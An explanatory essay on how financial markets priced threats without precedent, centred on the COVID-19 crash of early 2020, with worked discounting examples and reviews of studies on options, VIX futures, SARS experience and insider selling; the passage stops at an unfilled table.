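# How Markets Priced Shocks Without Precedent, from COVID-19 and the 2008 Crisis to the World Wars

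## How a price can be early, late or right about a new threat

The prices of shares, bonds and houses depend partly on investors' guesses about what could go wrong, and economists have long argued over how quickly those prices reflect a threat with no close precedent. COVID-19 is the best-known recent case. On 19 February 2020 the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, closed at a record 3,386.15. That day the World Health Organization's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) counted 2,006 deaths in China and cases in 25 other countries, and rated the global risk as high. Over the next five weeks the index lost about a third of its value. By 18 August it had passed its February record (Choe, Veiga and Troise, *S&P 500 hits a new record, erasing last of pandemic losses*, 2020).

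So February's investors look negligent judged by what had happened by March, but nearly vindicated judged by what had happened by August. The economists Robert Shiller and Burton Malkiel debated this that spring in A Wealth of Common Sense's *Does Covid-19 Prove the Stock Market is Inefficient?* (2020). Shiller wondered whether the "smart money" had been paying attention at all. Malkiel replied that prices are wrong all the time, and that nobody can be sure beforehand in which direction. Judging between them requires knowing what a price is supposed to get right.

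### A price is a forecast

A share entitles its owner to dividends, the cash that a company pays out to shareholders. Nobody knows what future dividends will be, so a buyer pays for the expected ones, marked down for the wait and the risk. The annual rate of markdown is the discount rate. For a single payment one year away,

price = expected payment ÷ (1 + discount rate).

At a discount rate of 5 percent, $105 expected a year from now is worth $100 today. A payment expected in two years is discounted twice, and the price of a share is the sum of the discounted payments from all future years. If investors expect the same dividend every year forever, that sum equals the dividend divided by the discount rate, so a share expected to pay $5 a year is worth $100 at a rate of 5 percent.

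Most of that $100 comes from dividends many years away. If the company pays no dividend next year but pays the rest as planned, the share loses only $4.76. But if the discount rate rises from 5 to 6 percent, the share drops to about $83, even though nobody has changed their dividend forecasts. Frightened investors can therefore push prices down a long way just by demanding a higher return for bearing risk.

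### Probability times loss

Now suppose that investors learn of a possible disaster. Without it the share is worth $100; with it, $70. If they put the chance at 5 percent, the average is 0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $70, or $98.50. In general,

fall in price ≈ rise in the probability of disaster × loss if it comes.

A new 5 percent chance of a 30 percent loss justifies a fall of 1.5 percent, from $100 to $98.50, which would pass for noise on many trading days. If the disaster then happens, the price drops to $70, a further fall of about 29 percent, and the first fall looks far too small. Nineteen times in twenty it doesn't happen, the price recovers the $1.50, and the first fall looks like an overreaction. In both cases, the first fall was the correct response to a 5 percent chance.

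*What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2003) estimated before the American invasion how much a war would lower share prices. It inferred the probability of war from the price of a contract on an online betting exchange that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein had lost power by a set date. When that probability rose by 10 percentage points, the S&P 500 fell by about 1.5 percent, so a move from no chance of war to certainty would lower American shares by about 15 percent. That estimate was an average over very different possible wars. The prices of options, contracts whose payoff depends on where the index ends up, implied a 70 percent chance that war would lower the market by up to 15 percent, a 20 percent chance of a fall between 15 and 30 percent, and a 10 percent chance of a larger fall.

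By the end of the data, the contract implied a 75 percent chance of war. On these figures, the index was already about 11 percent below its no-war level, and the outbreak should have lowered it by only about another 4 percent. Someone who looked only at the first day of fighting would have concluded that the war mattered little to investors.

The estimate held up fairly well. *Using Markets to Inform Policy* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2009) found that the same relationships continued in later data, and that the industries most sensitive to war news recovered when the war's immediate consequences proved better than investors had feared. However, Leigh and colleagues noted that the 15 percent figure was almost ten times too large to be explained by a temporary 1 or 2 percent dip in national income. Investors may have feared longer-lasting damage, or they may have wanted higher returns for holding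 shares in a dangerous year.

Multiplying a disaster's probability by the loss it would cause is a starting point, but the result is too low for disasters that leave everyone poorer. *Empirical Asset Pricing* (Campbell, 2014) sets out the standard theory, in which the price of a dollar payable only in a disaster depends on the probability of the disaster multiplied by how much investors would value an extra dollar if it came. If they would value that dollar twice as much as in normal times, a 5 percent chance affects prices like a chance of about 9.5 percent, and the fair fall is nearly 2.9 percent instead of 1.5.

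Few threats have a traded contract like the one on Saddam Hussein. Without one, an observer sees only how far the market fell and has to guess how likely investors thought the threat was and how much they expected to lose if it happened. A drop of 1.5 percent could equally reflect a 5 percent chance of losing 30 percent, a 15 percent chance of losing 10 percent, or a 2 percent chance of losing 75 percent.

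### What the efficient market hypothesis claims

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. In his classification, weak-form tests consider only past prices, semi-strong tests consider all public information, and strong-form tests also consider private information. News of a spreading virus or an army massing on a border is public, so most arguments about late repricing concern the semi-strong form.

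If prices already reflect public news, as the efficient-market hypothesis holds, no trading system based on that news can be expected to earn more than the normal return for the risk it takes. Competition produces this result, because investors who spot a neglected danger sell, and their selling lowers the price until it reflects the danger. Fama (1991), in a sequel also called *Efficient Capital Markets*, conceded that the extreme version of the hypothesis "is surely false", because finding information and trading on it cost money. In the more sensible version, prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it would cost more than it brings in.

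The economist John Cochrane, in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, points out that an efficient market can crash, so long as nobody could have predicted the crash. For Fama, disagreement among investors counts against efficiency only if some investors consistently make better judgments of the evidence than those implied by the price.

Malkiel applies the same standard when he argues that, if investors can exploit nothing "in a systematic way", it is very hard to call the market inefficient. Shiller replied by asking what "systematic" could mean when nobody had ever seen an epidemic close businesses across the world. That seems like the right question, because much of the best evidence for efficiency comes from event studies, in which researchers average the price reaction over many similar announcements to cancel out the noise. Campbell reports that many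 kinds of news move prices immediately with no drift afterwards, though prices tend to keep drifting after companies announce their earnings. Researchers can learn little from an average over hundreds of earnings reports about how investors handle something that has happened only once.

### Why a wrong-looking price proves so little

Anyone who calls a price wrong needs a view of the right one. Fama told Walker in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?* that you can't say prices reflect all information "unless you take a stance on what the price should be". That stance is a model of how much investors should earn for each kind of risk. Every test of market efficiency therefore also tests the model, and when the test fails, either could be wrong. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* illustrates it with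 the capital asset pricing model, under which a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the whole market. The data contradict the combination of this model and market efficiency, but they don't show which of the two is wrong.

The rebound of spring 2020 is hard to interpret for the same reason. The S&P 500 rose 30 percent between 23 March and 30 April while the death toll climbed. If the return that investors reasonably require is steady, March was a panic. But if investors in March reasonably demanded a very high return for holding shares through a pandemic, prices had to be low, and those who bought were compensated for a risk that few others would take. Fama concedes that irrational bubbles and rational swings in required returns can't be told apart in such data.

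Shiller had tried to avoid this problem in 1981. He compared stock prices with the dividends that companies later paid, discounted at a constant rate, and found that prices had swung far more than the dividends could justify. Critics attacked his statistical methods, but Campbell and Shiller corrected them and still found too much movement. The result is evidence against market efficiency, however, only if the discount rate should be constant or nearly so. The debate continues. *Why People Disagree About What Drives Stock Prices* (Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri, 2026) shows that estimates of how far prices stray from fundamental value depend almost entirely on the researcher's forecast of long-run returns.

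The joint hypothesis problem matters less over a few days, because the normal return over so short a time is close to zero under any of the models. This is less true in a crisis, when the return that investors demand can jump within days.

A second difficulty, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the model, is that prices can reflect a risk that has not yet shown up in the data. Mexico held the peso at a fixed rate to the dollar for more than twenty years, and throughout that time Mexican bank deposits paid more interest than American ones. Then in 1976 the government let the peso float, and it fell 46 percent. The extra interest, which had looked like free money, was compensation for the risk of such a fall. Economists call such cases peso problems. Suppose the chance of that 46 percent fall is 5 percent each year. An extra 2.3 percentage points of interest is then fair, yet there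 is a better than one-in-three chance that twenty years will pass without a devaluation. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) argues more generally that prices which allow for extreme outcomes can make markets "look flawed, even if they are not".

The opposite bias is also possible. When historians study a disaster because it happened, a price that implied a sensible 5 percent chance of it will look complacent.

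### Four tests of lateness

Since no single measure settles whether a price was late, it helps to put the same four questions to every case.

1. Was the evidence public? The repricing lag is the time between public evidence of a threat and a matching change in prices, so the clock starts only when investors could have known. On 5 February 2020 a writer at Econlib quoted a report that many leading infectious disease experts now expected a pandemic, suspected that the stock market disagreed, and kept his shares. "I was wrong," he wrote afterwards. Reassuring news belongs in the record too. On the day of the February high, Inquirer Business' *US stocks brush off latest loss, return to record heights* reported that new cases in China had fallen and that traders expected central banks to soften the blow.

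2. Did other assets, or better-informed traders, move first? If they did, somebody had understood the threat and the slower price had less excuse. Breugem, Corvino and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic Tail Risk*, found that in early February 2020 insurance against a deep fall grew relatively dearer for the industries least able to work from home, while the same measure for the whole index barely moved. This is suggestive, though less than a clean win for the early traders: those industries went on to fall about as much as the market did.

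3. Would a rule usable at the time have made money? Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, stress that a test of efficiency depends on trading profits available in "real time". The rule has to use only what investors knew on the day, pay its own trading costs, and carry the losses from every occasion on which it would have sold for nothing. Malkiel's example is 1996, when Shiller and Campbell showed the Federal Reserve that share prices were very high relative to earnings and its chairman warned of "irrational exuberance". Shares then rallied for about four years. One-off shocks make this test weaker than it looks. Traders who discover a recurring pattern compete it away, but a threat that comes once gives them nothing to practise on.

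4. Was the final price borne out? Here one compares the price with the profits, defaults or destruction that followed. The record of August 2020 flatters the investors of February, but the route there ran through government and central bank support on a scale that nobody had announced in February. A price can come out right by luck. It can also come out badly wrong after a fair bet, as the $98.50 share does one time in twenty.

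Investors may ignore public evidence for weeks without giving anyone else a dependable way to profit. Shiller partly conceded this about COVID-19. At the end of April 2020 the S&P 500 was only 14 percent below its peak, so investors who had been alert in February had gained little by then.

### What "without precedent" means

A precedent is an earlier event similar enough to a new threat that investors can use it to estimate the threat's odds and likely losses. Few threats are so new that nothing like them has ever happened. Epidemics, wars, defaults and property crashes all have long histories. More often, the event is missing from the data in investors' models or has not happened during traders' careers. In *Non Falsified Expectations and Asset Pricing*, Danthine and Donaldson (1999) study a rare event that investors may rationally expect even though the usual post-war data do not contain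 it.

A short record can make a recurring kind of disaster look impossible. During the market turmoil of 2007, bankers described losses 25 standard deviations from the average, several days in a row. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a single day like that would be expected about once in 10¹³⁵ years. Financial crises have recurred throughout the past eight centuries, so the estimate was presumably wrong because people had used a bell curve and fitted it to calm years.

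Investors may have a precedent for only one of the two things they must estimate, the probability of a threat and the size of the loss it would cause. In early 2020, they could use past epidemics to guess how far a virus might spread. But according to Shiller, they had no experience of governments and households shutting down business in response, and shareholders' losses depended heavily on that. When both estimates are uncertain, the range of defensible prices is very wide. An investor who sees a 1 percent chance of a 10 percent loss should mark shares down by 0.1 percent. Another, who reads the same news as a 20 percent chance of a 50 percent loss, should mark them down by 10 percent, and without a precedent neither can easily show that the other is wrong.

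## Stocks, options and other markets in January to March 2020

On 31 December 2019, seven weeks before the S&P 500 peaked, the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. Several economists later studied what investors did in those weeks, each using a different market. Ramelli and Wagner (2020), in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, followed the shares of individual American companies. Jackwerth (2020), in *What Do Index Options Teach Us About COVID-19?*, used options on the S&P 500 to estimate how likely a crash looked. Cheng (2020), in *Volatility Markets Underreacted to the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, studied futures on the VIX, an index of the stock volatility expected over the next 30 days. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reviewed bonds, credit and commodities in *A rude awakening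 for investors* (2020).

At 2:30 a.m. on 23 January, when there were 444 confirmed cases, the Chinese government locked down Wuhan and several nearby cities, affecting about 57 million people. *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2020) calls the size of the lockdown unprecedented in the history of public health. On 25 January, the first day of the lunar new year, the Communist Party's top leaders held an emergency meeting, their first ever on that holiday.

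| Date | Public evidence | Markets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | First report to the WHO of pneumonia cases in Wuhan | US shares reach a record in early January | Ramelli and Wagner; BIS |
| 20 January | Chinese health authorities confirm that the virus passes between people | US markets closed for a public holiday | Ramelli and Wagner |
| 23–27 January | China locks down Wuhan; fears of a pandemic grow | Share indices fall sharply worldwide on 27 January | Ru and colleagues; BIS |
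| Early February | Daily WHO updates report new cases | Chinese shares plunge when trading resumes; most other markets regain their losses | Jackwerth; BIS |
| 19 February | More than 2,000 deaths in China | S&P 500 peaks at 3,386 | Breugem and colleagues; Jackwerth |
| 23 February | Italy locks down almost 50,000 people, a day after its first deaths | Heavy selling from 24 February | Ramelli and Wagner |
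| 2 March | Cases soar in Europe; the US has had its first death | S&P 500 just under 3,100; VIX at 33 | Cheng |
| 11 March | WHO declares a pandemic; US announces a ban on travel from the EU | S&P 500 falls 9.5 percent the next day | Ramelli and Wagner; Jackwerth |
| 16 March | US national emergency in force since 13 March | VIX passes its 2008 peak | Ramelli and Wagner |
| 23 March | Federal Reserve announces support for corporate credit | S&P 500 reaches its low, 34 percent below the peak | Ramelli and Wagner; Jackwerth |

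The length of the repricing lag depends on the starting event. American shares started to fall more than seven weeks after the first report to the WHO and a month after the confirmation of human transmission. But Italy's lockdown came on a Sunday, and the heavy selling began the next day, so anyone who thinks Italy was the first real evidence of a worldwide threat can argue that there was hardly any lag.

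### Bonds, copper and oil before the peak

Many other markets had moved well before shares peaked. By 5 February copper had lost 8.5 percent since the start of the year and oil was 20 percent below its last high, according to Axios' *Stock market rallies despite coronavirus outbreak* (2020). By 11 February the yield on ten-year US government bonds, which falls when investors bid up safe assets, had dropped by more than 30 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and gold had gained about $50 an ounce. The S&P 500 set a record that day, according to Bloomberg's *Stocks cast aside virus risks buffeting all other asset classes* (2020).

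The evidence does not establish that commodity and bond traders understood the pandemic and stock traders didn't. The price of copper depends heavily on demand over the next few months, and China uses half of the world's supply. With Chinese factories idle and copper piling up in warehouses, the price would have dropped even if every trader had been certain that the outbreak would be over by summer. Oil producers did not expect a catastrophe. In mid-February OPEC, the oil exporters' group, had cut its forecast of demand in 2020 by 200,000 barrels a day, roughly 0.2 percent of world consumption. Reuters' *Take five in sickness and in health* (2020) reports that figure and asks whether "gloomy Dr Copper" or the stock market was right. Both could have been right, because a share's value comes mostly from dividends many years away.

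The fall in bond yields is harder to explain away, because a ten-year yield depends on what investors expect over the longer run. The BIS found that inflation-adjusted yields also fell, which is consistent with worries about growth. But it attributed much of the drop in the ten-year yield to a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds. Investors were also betting on Federal Reserve rate cuts, and had been since before the outbreak.

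Lower interest rates also support share prices. If the discount rate falls from 5 to 4.7 percent, a $100 share with a steady dividend becomes worth about $106. The dividend could then fall permanently by 6 percent and the share would still trade at $100. So investors could have expected real damage and still paid record prices, provided they thought the lower rates would last and did not demand a higher return for taking risk. A strategist at the bank UBS made a similar argument at the time, that shares looked cheap relative to bonds.

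Lenders to risky companies were nearly as calm as shareholders. In January, heavily indebted companies raised twice as much through leveraged loans as in January 2019. The BIS estimated the extra return lenders demanded beyond what they needed to cover likely defaults. In the United States, this premium rose from about the 30th percentile of its historical range in early January to slightly above the 45th in late February, so investors were still charging less than usual for the risk of corporate default after the sell-off had begun.

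Investors in China reacted more violently, but not for long. When mainland markets reopened on 3 February after the new year holiday, more than 2,600 stocks fell by the 10 percent daily limit, and copper and crude oil fell by their own limits (Horta e Costa, 2020, *Chinese markets plummet amid coronavirus spread in first trading since New Year*). The CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, closed 7.9 percent lower, its worst day since August 2015 (China Daily, 2020, *China stocks plunge 8% amid virus fears*). A newspaper published by the Chinese central bank blamed "irrational or even panic elements". The S&P 500 was then 3.1 percent below its level of 17 January (Fortune, 2020). Two days later the index had recovered almost all of that loss. By 14 February Chinese shares had nearly recovered as well, so even investors in the country with almost all the cases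 were treating the epidemic as a brief interruption.

Taken together, these prices fit an expectation of a sharp and short Chinese slowdown with some spillover to trade.

### Which companies' shares fell first

If that was the expectation, companies that did business with China should have suffered first. Ramelli and Wagner tested this on American companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers about 98 percent of the value of the US stock market. They divided the early part of the year into three periods: "Incubation" from 2 to 17 January, before Chinese authorities had confirmed human-to-human transmission; "Outbreak" from 20 January to 21 February; and "Fever" from 24 February to 20 March. The average company's shares fell 38.8 percent over the three periods, with almost all of the loss during Fever.

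To measure a company's exposure to China, they counted how often its annual report mentioned the country in connection with imports or exports. They compared companies within the same industry, adjusting for size, profitability, valuation and how strongly each share usually moved with the market. About 42 percent of the companies reported some trade with China. During the Outbreak period, each additional mention was associated with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower. Companies with exposure one standard deviation (13.36 mentions) higher lost about 1.4 percent more. Over the Incubation and Outbreak periods combined, companies with any China exposure did 2.27 percent worse than comparable companies without it.

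After adjusting for movements in the whole market, Ramelli and Wagner found that a small part of this gap had opened by 17 January. Not until 22 January did an American company, United Airlines, discuss the virus on a conference call with investors. *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Wagner and Ramelli, 2020), an early version of the paper, concluded that sophisticated investors had apparently begun to price the virus in the first half of January. The trade deal that the United States and China signed on 15 January is an unlikely explanation, because it should have helped exporters to China. Still, the January effect is slight and the data on exposure dated from 2017, so the evidence supports little more than the claim that some investors were paying attention.

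After the Italian lockdown, as new cases fell in China and rose in Europe and the United States, companies with ties to China no longer did worse than others, and on one measure they did slightly better. Investors now sold shares in companies that might run out of money. Debt had made little difference to returns before 24 February. In the Fever period, a company whose ratio of debt to assets was one standard deviation (about 23 percentage points) higher lost roughly 3 percent more. Extra cash reduced losses by a similar amount. The effect of debt was larger in companies with little cash, and it became especially strong from the week of 9 March.

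The winners and losers among industries changed too:

- Food retailers had lagged in January and February, then surged in March.
- Hotels, restaurants and other consumer services had kept pace with the market until 21 February, and afterwards fell furthest.
- Energy companies did badly throughout.

Conference calls between managers and analysts showed the same pattern. Ramelli and Wagner studied transcripts of 2,736 calls by 1,945 companies from 20 January to 20 March. In the Outbreak period, calls that mentioned the virus were more negative at companies with large foreign sales. In the Fever period, they were more negative at companies with large debts, and analysts asked more about the virus at companies that were short of cash.

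These results show that investors in February had noticed the virus and had sold the companies most obviously exposed to it. But the penalty of 1 or 2 percent on companies that traded with China was a response to broken supply chains. Returns before 24 February show no sign that investors were preparing for a shutdown of the American economy, which hit consumer services and indebted companies hardest when it came a few weeks later.

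One check on that reading is the Federal Reserve's announcement on 23 March that it would buy corporate debt. This should have helped companies with large debts most, and their shares did outperform for three days. By 3 April the gain had disappeared, and their shares lagged those of less indebted companies by more than before the announcement, even though Congress had passed a $2 trillion relief bill in the meantime.

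### The odds of a crash in option prices

Option prices contain more detail than a share index, which is a single number. A call option pays the amount by which the index ends above a set level, the strike price. A trader who buys one call at 2,950, sells two at 3,000 and buys one at 3,050 has a bet that pays only if the index finishes between 2,950 and 3,050, with a maximum of $50 at exactly 3,000. If the bet costs $1, the implied odds of a finish within 25 points of 3,000 are about 2 percent. Repeating this calculation at every level gives the risk-neutral distribution, the odds of future prices implied by options. These odds overstate the chance of a crash because investors will pay extra for a payout during one.

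Jackwerth drew this distribution for several dates in 2020. On 20 February, the day after the peak, he found no sign of the coming crash. By 28 February there was some concern. On 16 March the odds for options expiring in December had two separate peaks. He could reproduce them by mixing two scenarios:

- A crash, with a 42 percent chance, in which the S&P 500 would end up around 1,505.
- A recovery, with a 58 percent chance, in which it would end up around 2,966, not far below its level before the crisis.

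The scenarios were 1,461 points apart. The same method had put them only about 600 points apart on both 2 January and 20 February.

The 42 percent chance of losing more than half of February's value partly reflected investors' dislike of losses. When Jackwerth removed an estimate of that dislike, the two scenarios moved to within 300 points of each other, and the expected index level in December was 3,009. On that estimate, investors did not expect the index to regain its February record of 3,386 before the end of the year, but it did so in August. In hindsight, the outlook implied by option prices was too pessimistic in mid-March by about as much as it had been too optimistic in mid-February.

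American investors were not unusually slow to react. In *Covid-19 and market expectations*, Hanke, Kosolapova and Weissensteiner (2020) compared options on share indices in the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, and found that the first reaction was "late, abrupt and simultaneous" in all six. Differences appeared only weeks later, when, by Weissensteiner's account, the outlook was worst for Italy and fairly good for Britain despite its many deaths. Investors were apparently all waiting for the same news, because the virus reached the six countries at different times and the options should have moved on different dates if investors had been following local case counts.

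Breugem and colleagues found the early warning in the three sectors least able to work from home by studying options on nine funds, each holding the S&P 500 companies in one sector. For each fund, they measured how much more expensive it was to insure against a very large fall than against a modest one. For the whole index, that measure rose slightly from 0.157 to 0.167 before the peak, then jumped to 0.54.

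The rise in those three sectors (consumer staples, consumer discretionary goods and materials) is the best evidence that option traders saw more than a trade problem, but it has weaknesses. The ranking of sectors comes from a study of remote work published in 2020, so an investor at the start of February would have had to guess that working from home would matter. Ordinary measures of expected volatility, sorted in the same way, gave no early warning. Makers of materials and consumer goods also had good reason to fear a Chinese slowdown, regardless of whether American offices closed. Food retailers did well once lockdown came, so early fear of a lockdown would be an odd reason for the rise in staples. Some traders may have foreseen social distancing, but worries about trade could also explain the prices.

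Jackwerth also looked at who was buying protection against a falling market. He saw no pattern in any group's trades in the four weeks to 20 February. In the four weeks to 16 March, the financial firms that belong to the options clearing house reduced their exposure to a fall. Small private investors did so on a large scale only in the four weeks to 16 April, when the market was already recovering and they no longer needed the protection. He describes the firms as having bought ahead of the crash, which seems to overstate their foresight a little, since most of the crash happened during the four weeks to 16 March.

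### A rule that made money in March

The evidence so far concerns investors who were calm before 19 February. Cheng found that investors made a different kind of mistake after the danger had become obvious.

His test uses VIX futures, contracts whose final value equals the VIX on a set date. The VIX averages around 20 over the long run and tends to drift back there after a spike, so a future should cost less than the VIX itself when the VIX is high. The difficulty is to say how much less. Cheng used a standard statistical model that forecasts the VIX from nothing but its own past values. Then

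premium = futures price − forecast.

The premium should normally be positive because VIX futures pay off when markets are in turmoil, and people pay more for such insurance than they expect to get back. It has been positive on average since trading began in 2004, and it was still positive on 21 February 2020.

The VIX was 33 on 2 March, up from 17 little more than a week earlier. The future that expired on 18 March cost 26, and the model's forecast for that date was just above 30, so the premium was about minus 4. Buyers could get insurance for less than its expected payout in a week when cases were soaring in Europe. The model used no information about the virus, so a trader who knew anything alarming about it had even more reason to buy.

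Ten days later the discount was larger. On 12 March the VIX jumped from 54 to 75, but the March future rose only 12 points, to 58, against a forecast of 65. The VIX later reached 83, and the future settled at 70. An investor who bought the future at 26 on 2 March and held it until settlement would have made about 170 percent before costs.

That trade is easy to identify in hindsight, so Cheng also tested a mechanical rule of buying VIX futures whenever the premium had been negative two days before and holding cash otherwise. After paying the full gap between buying and selling prices, the strategy made more than 200 percent from 1 February to 27 March. It kept most of that gain despite losses in early April.

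Cheng acknowledges that a few months of data prove little. But he had published the pattern in 2019, using data up to 2015. A version of the rule that also bets against futures when the premium is positive had worked over the whole history of the market. It returned an average of 3.4 percent a month after trading costs and an adjustment for market risk. A result that strong would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. The autumn of 2008 looks similar. On 10 October the VIX hit 70, while the November future traded at 38, some 20 points below the forecast.

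Burton Malkiel asked for a mistake that investors can exploit systematically, and this result comes much closer to that than anything else from early 2020. VIX futures prices generally respond too little when risk rises, and COVID-19 was a large instance of this. The rule relied on that general tendency, so it required no opinion about viruses. For the same reason, the result has no bearing on whether shares were too expensive in January or early February, when the premium looked normal.

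Cheng leaves open whether the futures were mispriced. The rational explanation is that investors expected governments to step in as conditions worsened. Insurance against further turmoil is worth less if the turmoil is likely to bring a rescue, and big swings can also be upward. The behavioural explanation, which Cheng takes from a model by Lochstoer and Muir, is that people adjust their expectations of volatility too slowly, so prices lag behind events. Traders who noticed the mistake may also have been unable to bet enough to correct it. Publishing an anomaly tends to weaken it, and this one came back stronger, which favours the rational explanation. But that explanation requires investors to have seen potential gains in volatility in the same weeks that they were dumping indebted companies, so slow adjustment seems more natural.

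### Countries that remembered SARS

The nearest precedent for COVID-19 was SARS, a disease caused by a related virus, which spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003. It infected just over 8,000 people and killed 774. If investors reacted slowly to COVID-19 because they lacked experience, those in countries that had SARS outbreaks should have reacted faster.

The three economists who wrote about the Wuhan lockdown also tested this on share prices around the world in *What Do We Learn from SARS-CoV-1 to SARS-CoV-2* (2020). In late January, markets fell faster and further in countries that had suffered from SARS. The gap lasted for weeks, until the outbreaks in South Korea and Italy, when shares in the other countries began to tumble. The paper calls this an important underreaction by investors without the earlier experience. Research at RMIT University in Melbourne also found that markets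 reacted faster in countries where people had died of SARS.

Internet searches suggest that attention was the cause. From 20 to 31 January, people in the 28 countries and territories with SARS cases in 2003 searched Google for "SARS" twice as intensively as people in 150 others. The ratio was five to one for places where SARS had killed people. Interest in the 150 others rose sharply only in March. Closeness to China and trade with it could also explain the difference, so Ru and colleagues left out mainland China, adjusted for trade, continent and current case numbers, and repeated the comparison outside Asia. The difference remained. In the journal version of their paper, they linked early searching to deeper falls in share prices in the countries with SARS experience.

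Memory of SARS evidently made investors pay attention to COVID-19 sooner, but it is less clear that it helped them estimate the losses more accurately. After 11 March, countries without SARS deaths had on average 59 percent more COVID-19 cases per person, so the markets that fell first tended to be in places that the virus later hit less hard. Governments in those places had acted sooner, which investors may or may not have expected in January.

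*Covid-19 and SARS* (BIS, 2020) compares how share prices responded to the two epidemics, after removing the part of each country's returns that followed world markets. On this measure, Chinese shares were down more than 5 percent ten trading days after the first news of COVID-19, a loss that had taken about 20 days in 2003. The BIS suggests that the Chinese authorities' forceful response may have alerted investors sooner. Other emerging Asian markets also fell harder at first than they had in 2003, but in the United States and Japan the first 25 trading days looked roughly the same in both epidemics. The comparison is rough, because SARS coincided with a weak world economy and the approach of the Iraq war.

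The precedent of SARS could mislead investors as well as warn them. People who had lived through SARS took COVID-19 seriously, but the data from that outbreak gave others grounds to expect a quick recovery. In February 2020, a strategist at the Japanese broker SMBC Nikko cited the Chinese economy's steep rebound after SARS as one reason shares were holding up. By 19 February, though, COVID-19 had killed more than two and a half times as many people as SARS ever did. H1N1 influenza and Ebola had barely disturbed markets, which may also have kept investors calm.

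### Executives and senators

Some people outside the main trading firms might have known more than the market did. Henry, Rawson and Plesko compared American executives whose companies had ties to China with other executives. Those with ties to China sold shares in their own companies early in the outbreak and avoided losses of about $300 million, according to UConn Today's *UConn Professor* (2022). Only sales not scheduled in advance were unusually profitable, as expected if the executives were responding to news. Walton College's *How geographic company connections shielded executives from stock market losses* reports that the researchers found no evidence of illegal trading. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading and Geographic Proximity* (2020), they attribute the result to these executives paying closer attention and better understanding what the virus could do to their companies.

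Pulliam, Jones and Fuller reported a larger and more publicized figure in *Bezos, Other Corporate Executives Sold Shares Just in Time*. They counted $9.2 billion of share sales by top executives between the start of February and 20 March, which saved the executives up to $1.9 billion. But executives sell shares every month, so the total means little without a normal month for comparison. Adams and Balogh (2020), in *Insider trading data reveals pandemic is a time for questioning not answering*, also found the count hard to replicate because the standard database then stopped at June 2019, so they collected the filings themselves, going back to 2010. The study of executives with ties to China is better evidence because it has a comparison group.

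The most controversial sales were by politicians. Fortune (2020) reported that Senator Richard Burr sold up to $1.7 million of shares on 13 February, including stakes in hotel companies. He and Senator Kelly Loeffler, who also sold shares near the peak, had access to private briefings on the virus. Both said they had traded for other reasons, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did Congress Trade Ahead on News of Covid-19?* (2020). Bruce Sacerdote, an economist at Dartmouth College, studied senators' trades from 2012 to March 2020 with two students. He regarded these sales as an exception to the general pattern but thought it "not at all clear" that private information prompted them (Dartmouth's *U.S. Senators’ Stock Picks Do Not Appear to Reflect an Inside Trader’s Edge* (2020)). Two sellers are too few to test whether it did, and anyone could have made the same sale on 13 February using public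 news alone.

### Was it reasonable to wait for Italy?

On 11 February Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, called the effect of the virus on markets "exaggerated". JPMorgan strategists led by Nikolaos Panigirtzoglou, however, thought it "complacent" to expect that Chinese weakness would do little harm elsewhere.

Investors had some reason to wait, because the outbreak might well have ended in China. Until 31 January there were fewer than 150 confirmed cases outside the mainland. Governments had stopped SARS, a related virus, with far less drastic measures than China was now taking. Central banks were ready to cut interest rates. Jackwerth similarly explains the long wait by noting that most companies in the S&P 500 had little exposure to China, so investors had little reason to sell while the epidemic was a Chinese problem. News that it was no longer just a Chinese problem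 arrived over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, and investors sold on Monday.

The trouble with this defence is that investors needed only to give the spread of the virus a fair probability, and on 19 February the index stood at a record. How large a probability could that record have contained? Suppose, generously, that lower interest rates had made shares worth 6 percent more, and that worry about the virus had cancelled the whole gain. Call the price at the peak 100. Shares would then have been worth 106 if the outbreak stayed in China and, judging by the low of 23 March, 66 if it did not. With a probability p of a pandemic,

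106 − 40p = 100,

which makes p 15 percent. If the low was a panic and the level at the end of April, 14 percent below the peak, is a better guide to what a pandemic did to share values, then the loss is 20 instead of 40 and p is 30 percent. With less help from interest rates, both figures drop towards zero.

Many leading infectious disease experts already expected a pandemic at the start of February, so a 15 percent or even a 30 percent chance looks too low. This is the strongest reason to think that shares were too expensive at the peak, and it doesn't depend on hindsight. But an investor could have agreed with the experts about the virus without expecting closed shops and grounded aircraft. If the investor assumed that business would carry on as it had through earlier epidemics, they could have expected a loss of 5 or 10 percent and thought the price was about right.

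## What dividend futures showed during the COVID-19 crash

Judging how complacent investors were in February requires knowing how much a pandemic should have lowered share prices, and the low of 23 March is a doubtful guide. The level of an index doesn't show how much of a fall comes from lower expected dividends and how much from a higher discount rate. Dividend futures help separate the two. Each contract pays a stock index's dividends for one named year, so its price depends on that year alone.

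### An index as a sum of yearly dividends

An index is worth the sum of its discounted dividends, so its value can be split by the year in which those dividends are paid. In *A Stock Return Decomposition Using Observables*, Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen (2022) calculated that the first ten years of dividends made up only 17 percent of the S&P 500's value at the start of 2020, and the first thirty years made up 44 percent.

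An index that will pay $2 in dividends next year, with dividends growing by 3 percent a year and a discount rate of 5 percent, is worth $100. The first ten years of dividends account for $17.50 of that. If a pandemic halves the dividends of years 1 and 2, after which they return to their old path, the index loses less than $2. If frightened investors also raise their discount rate from 5 to 5.8 percent, the index drops to about $70.

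| Dividends paid in | Value before | Value after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
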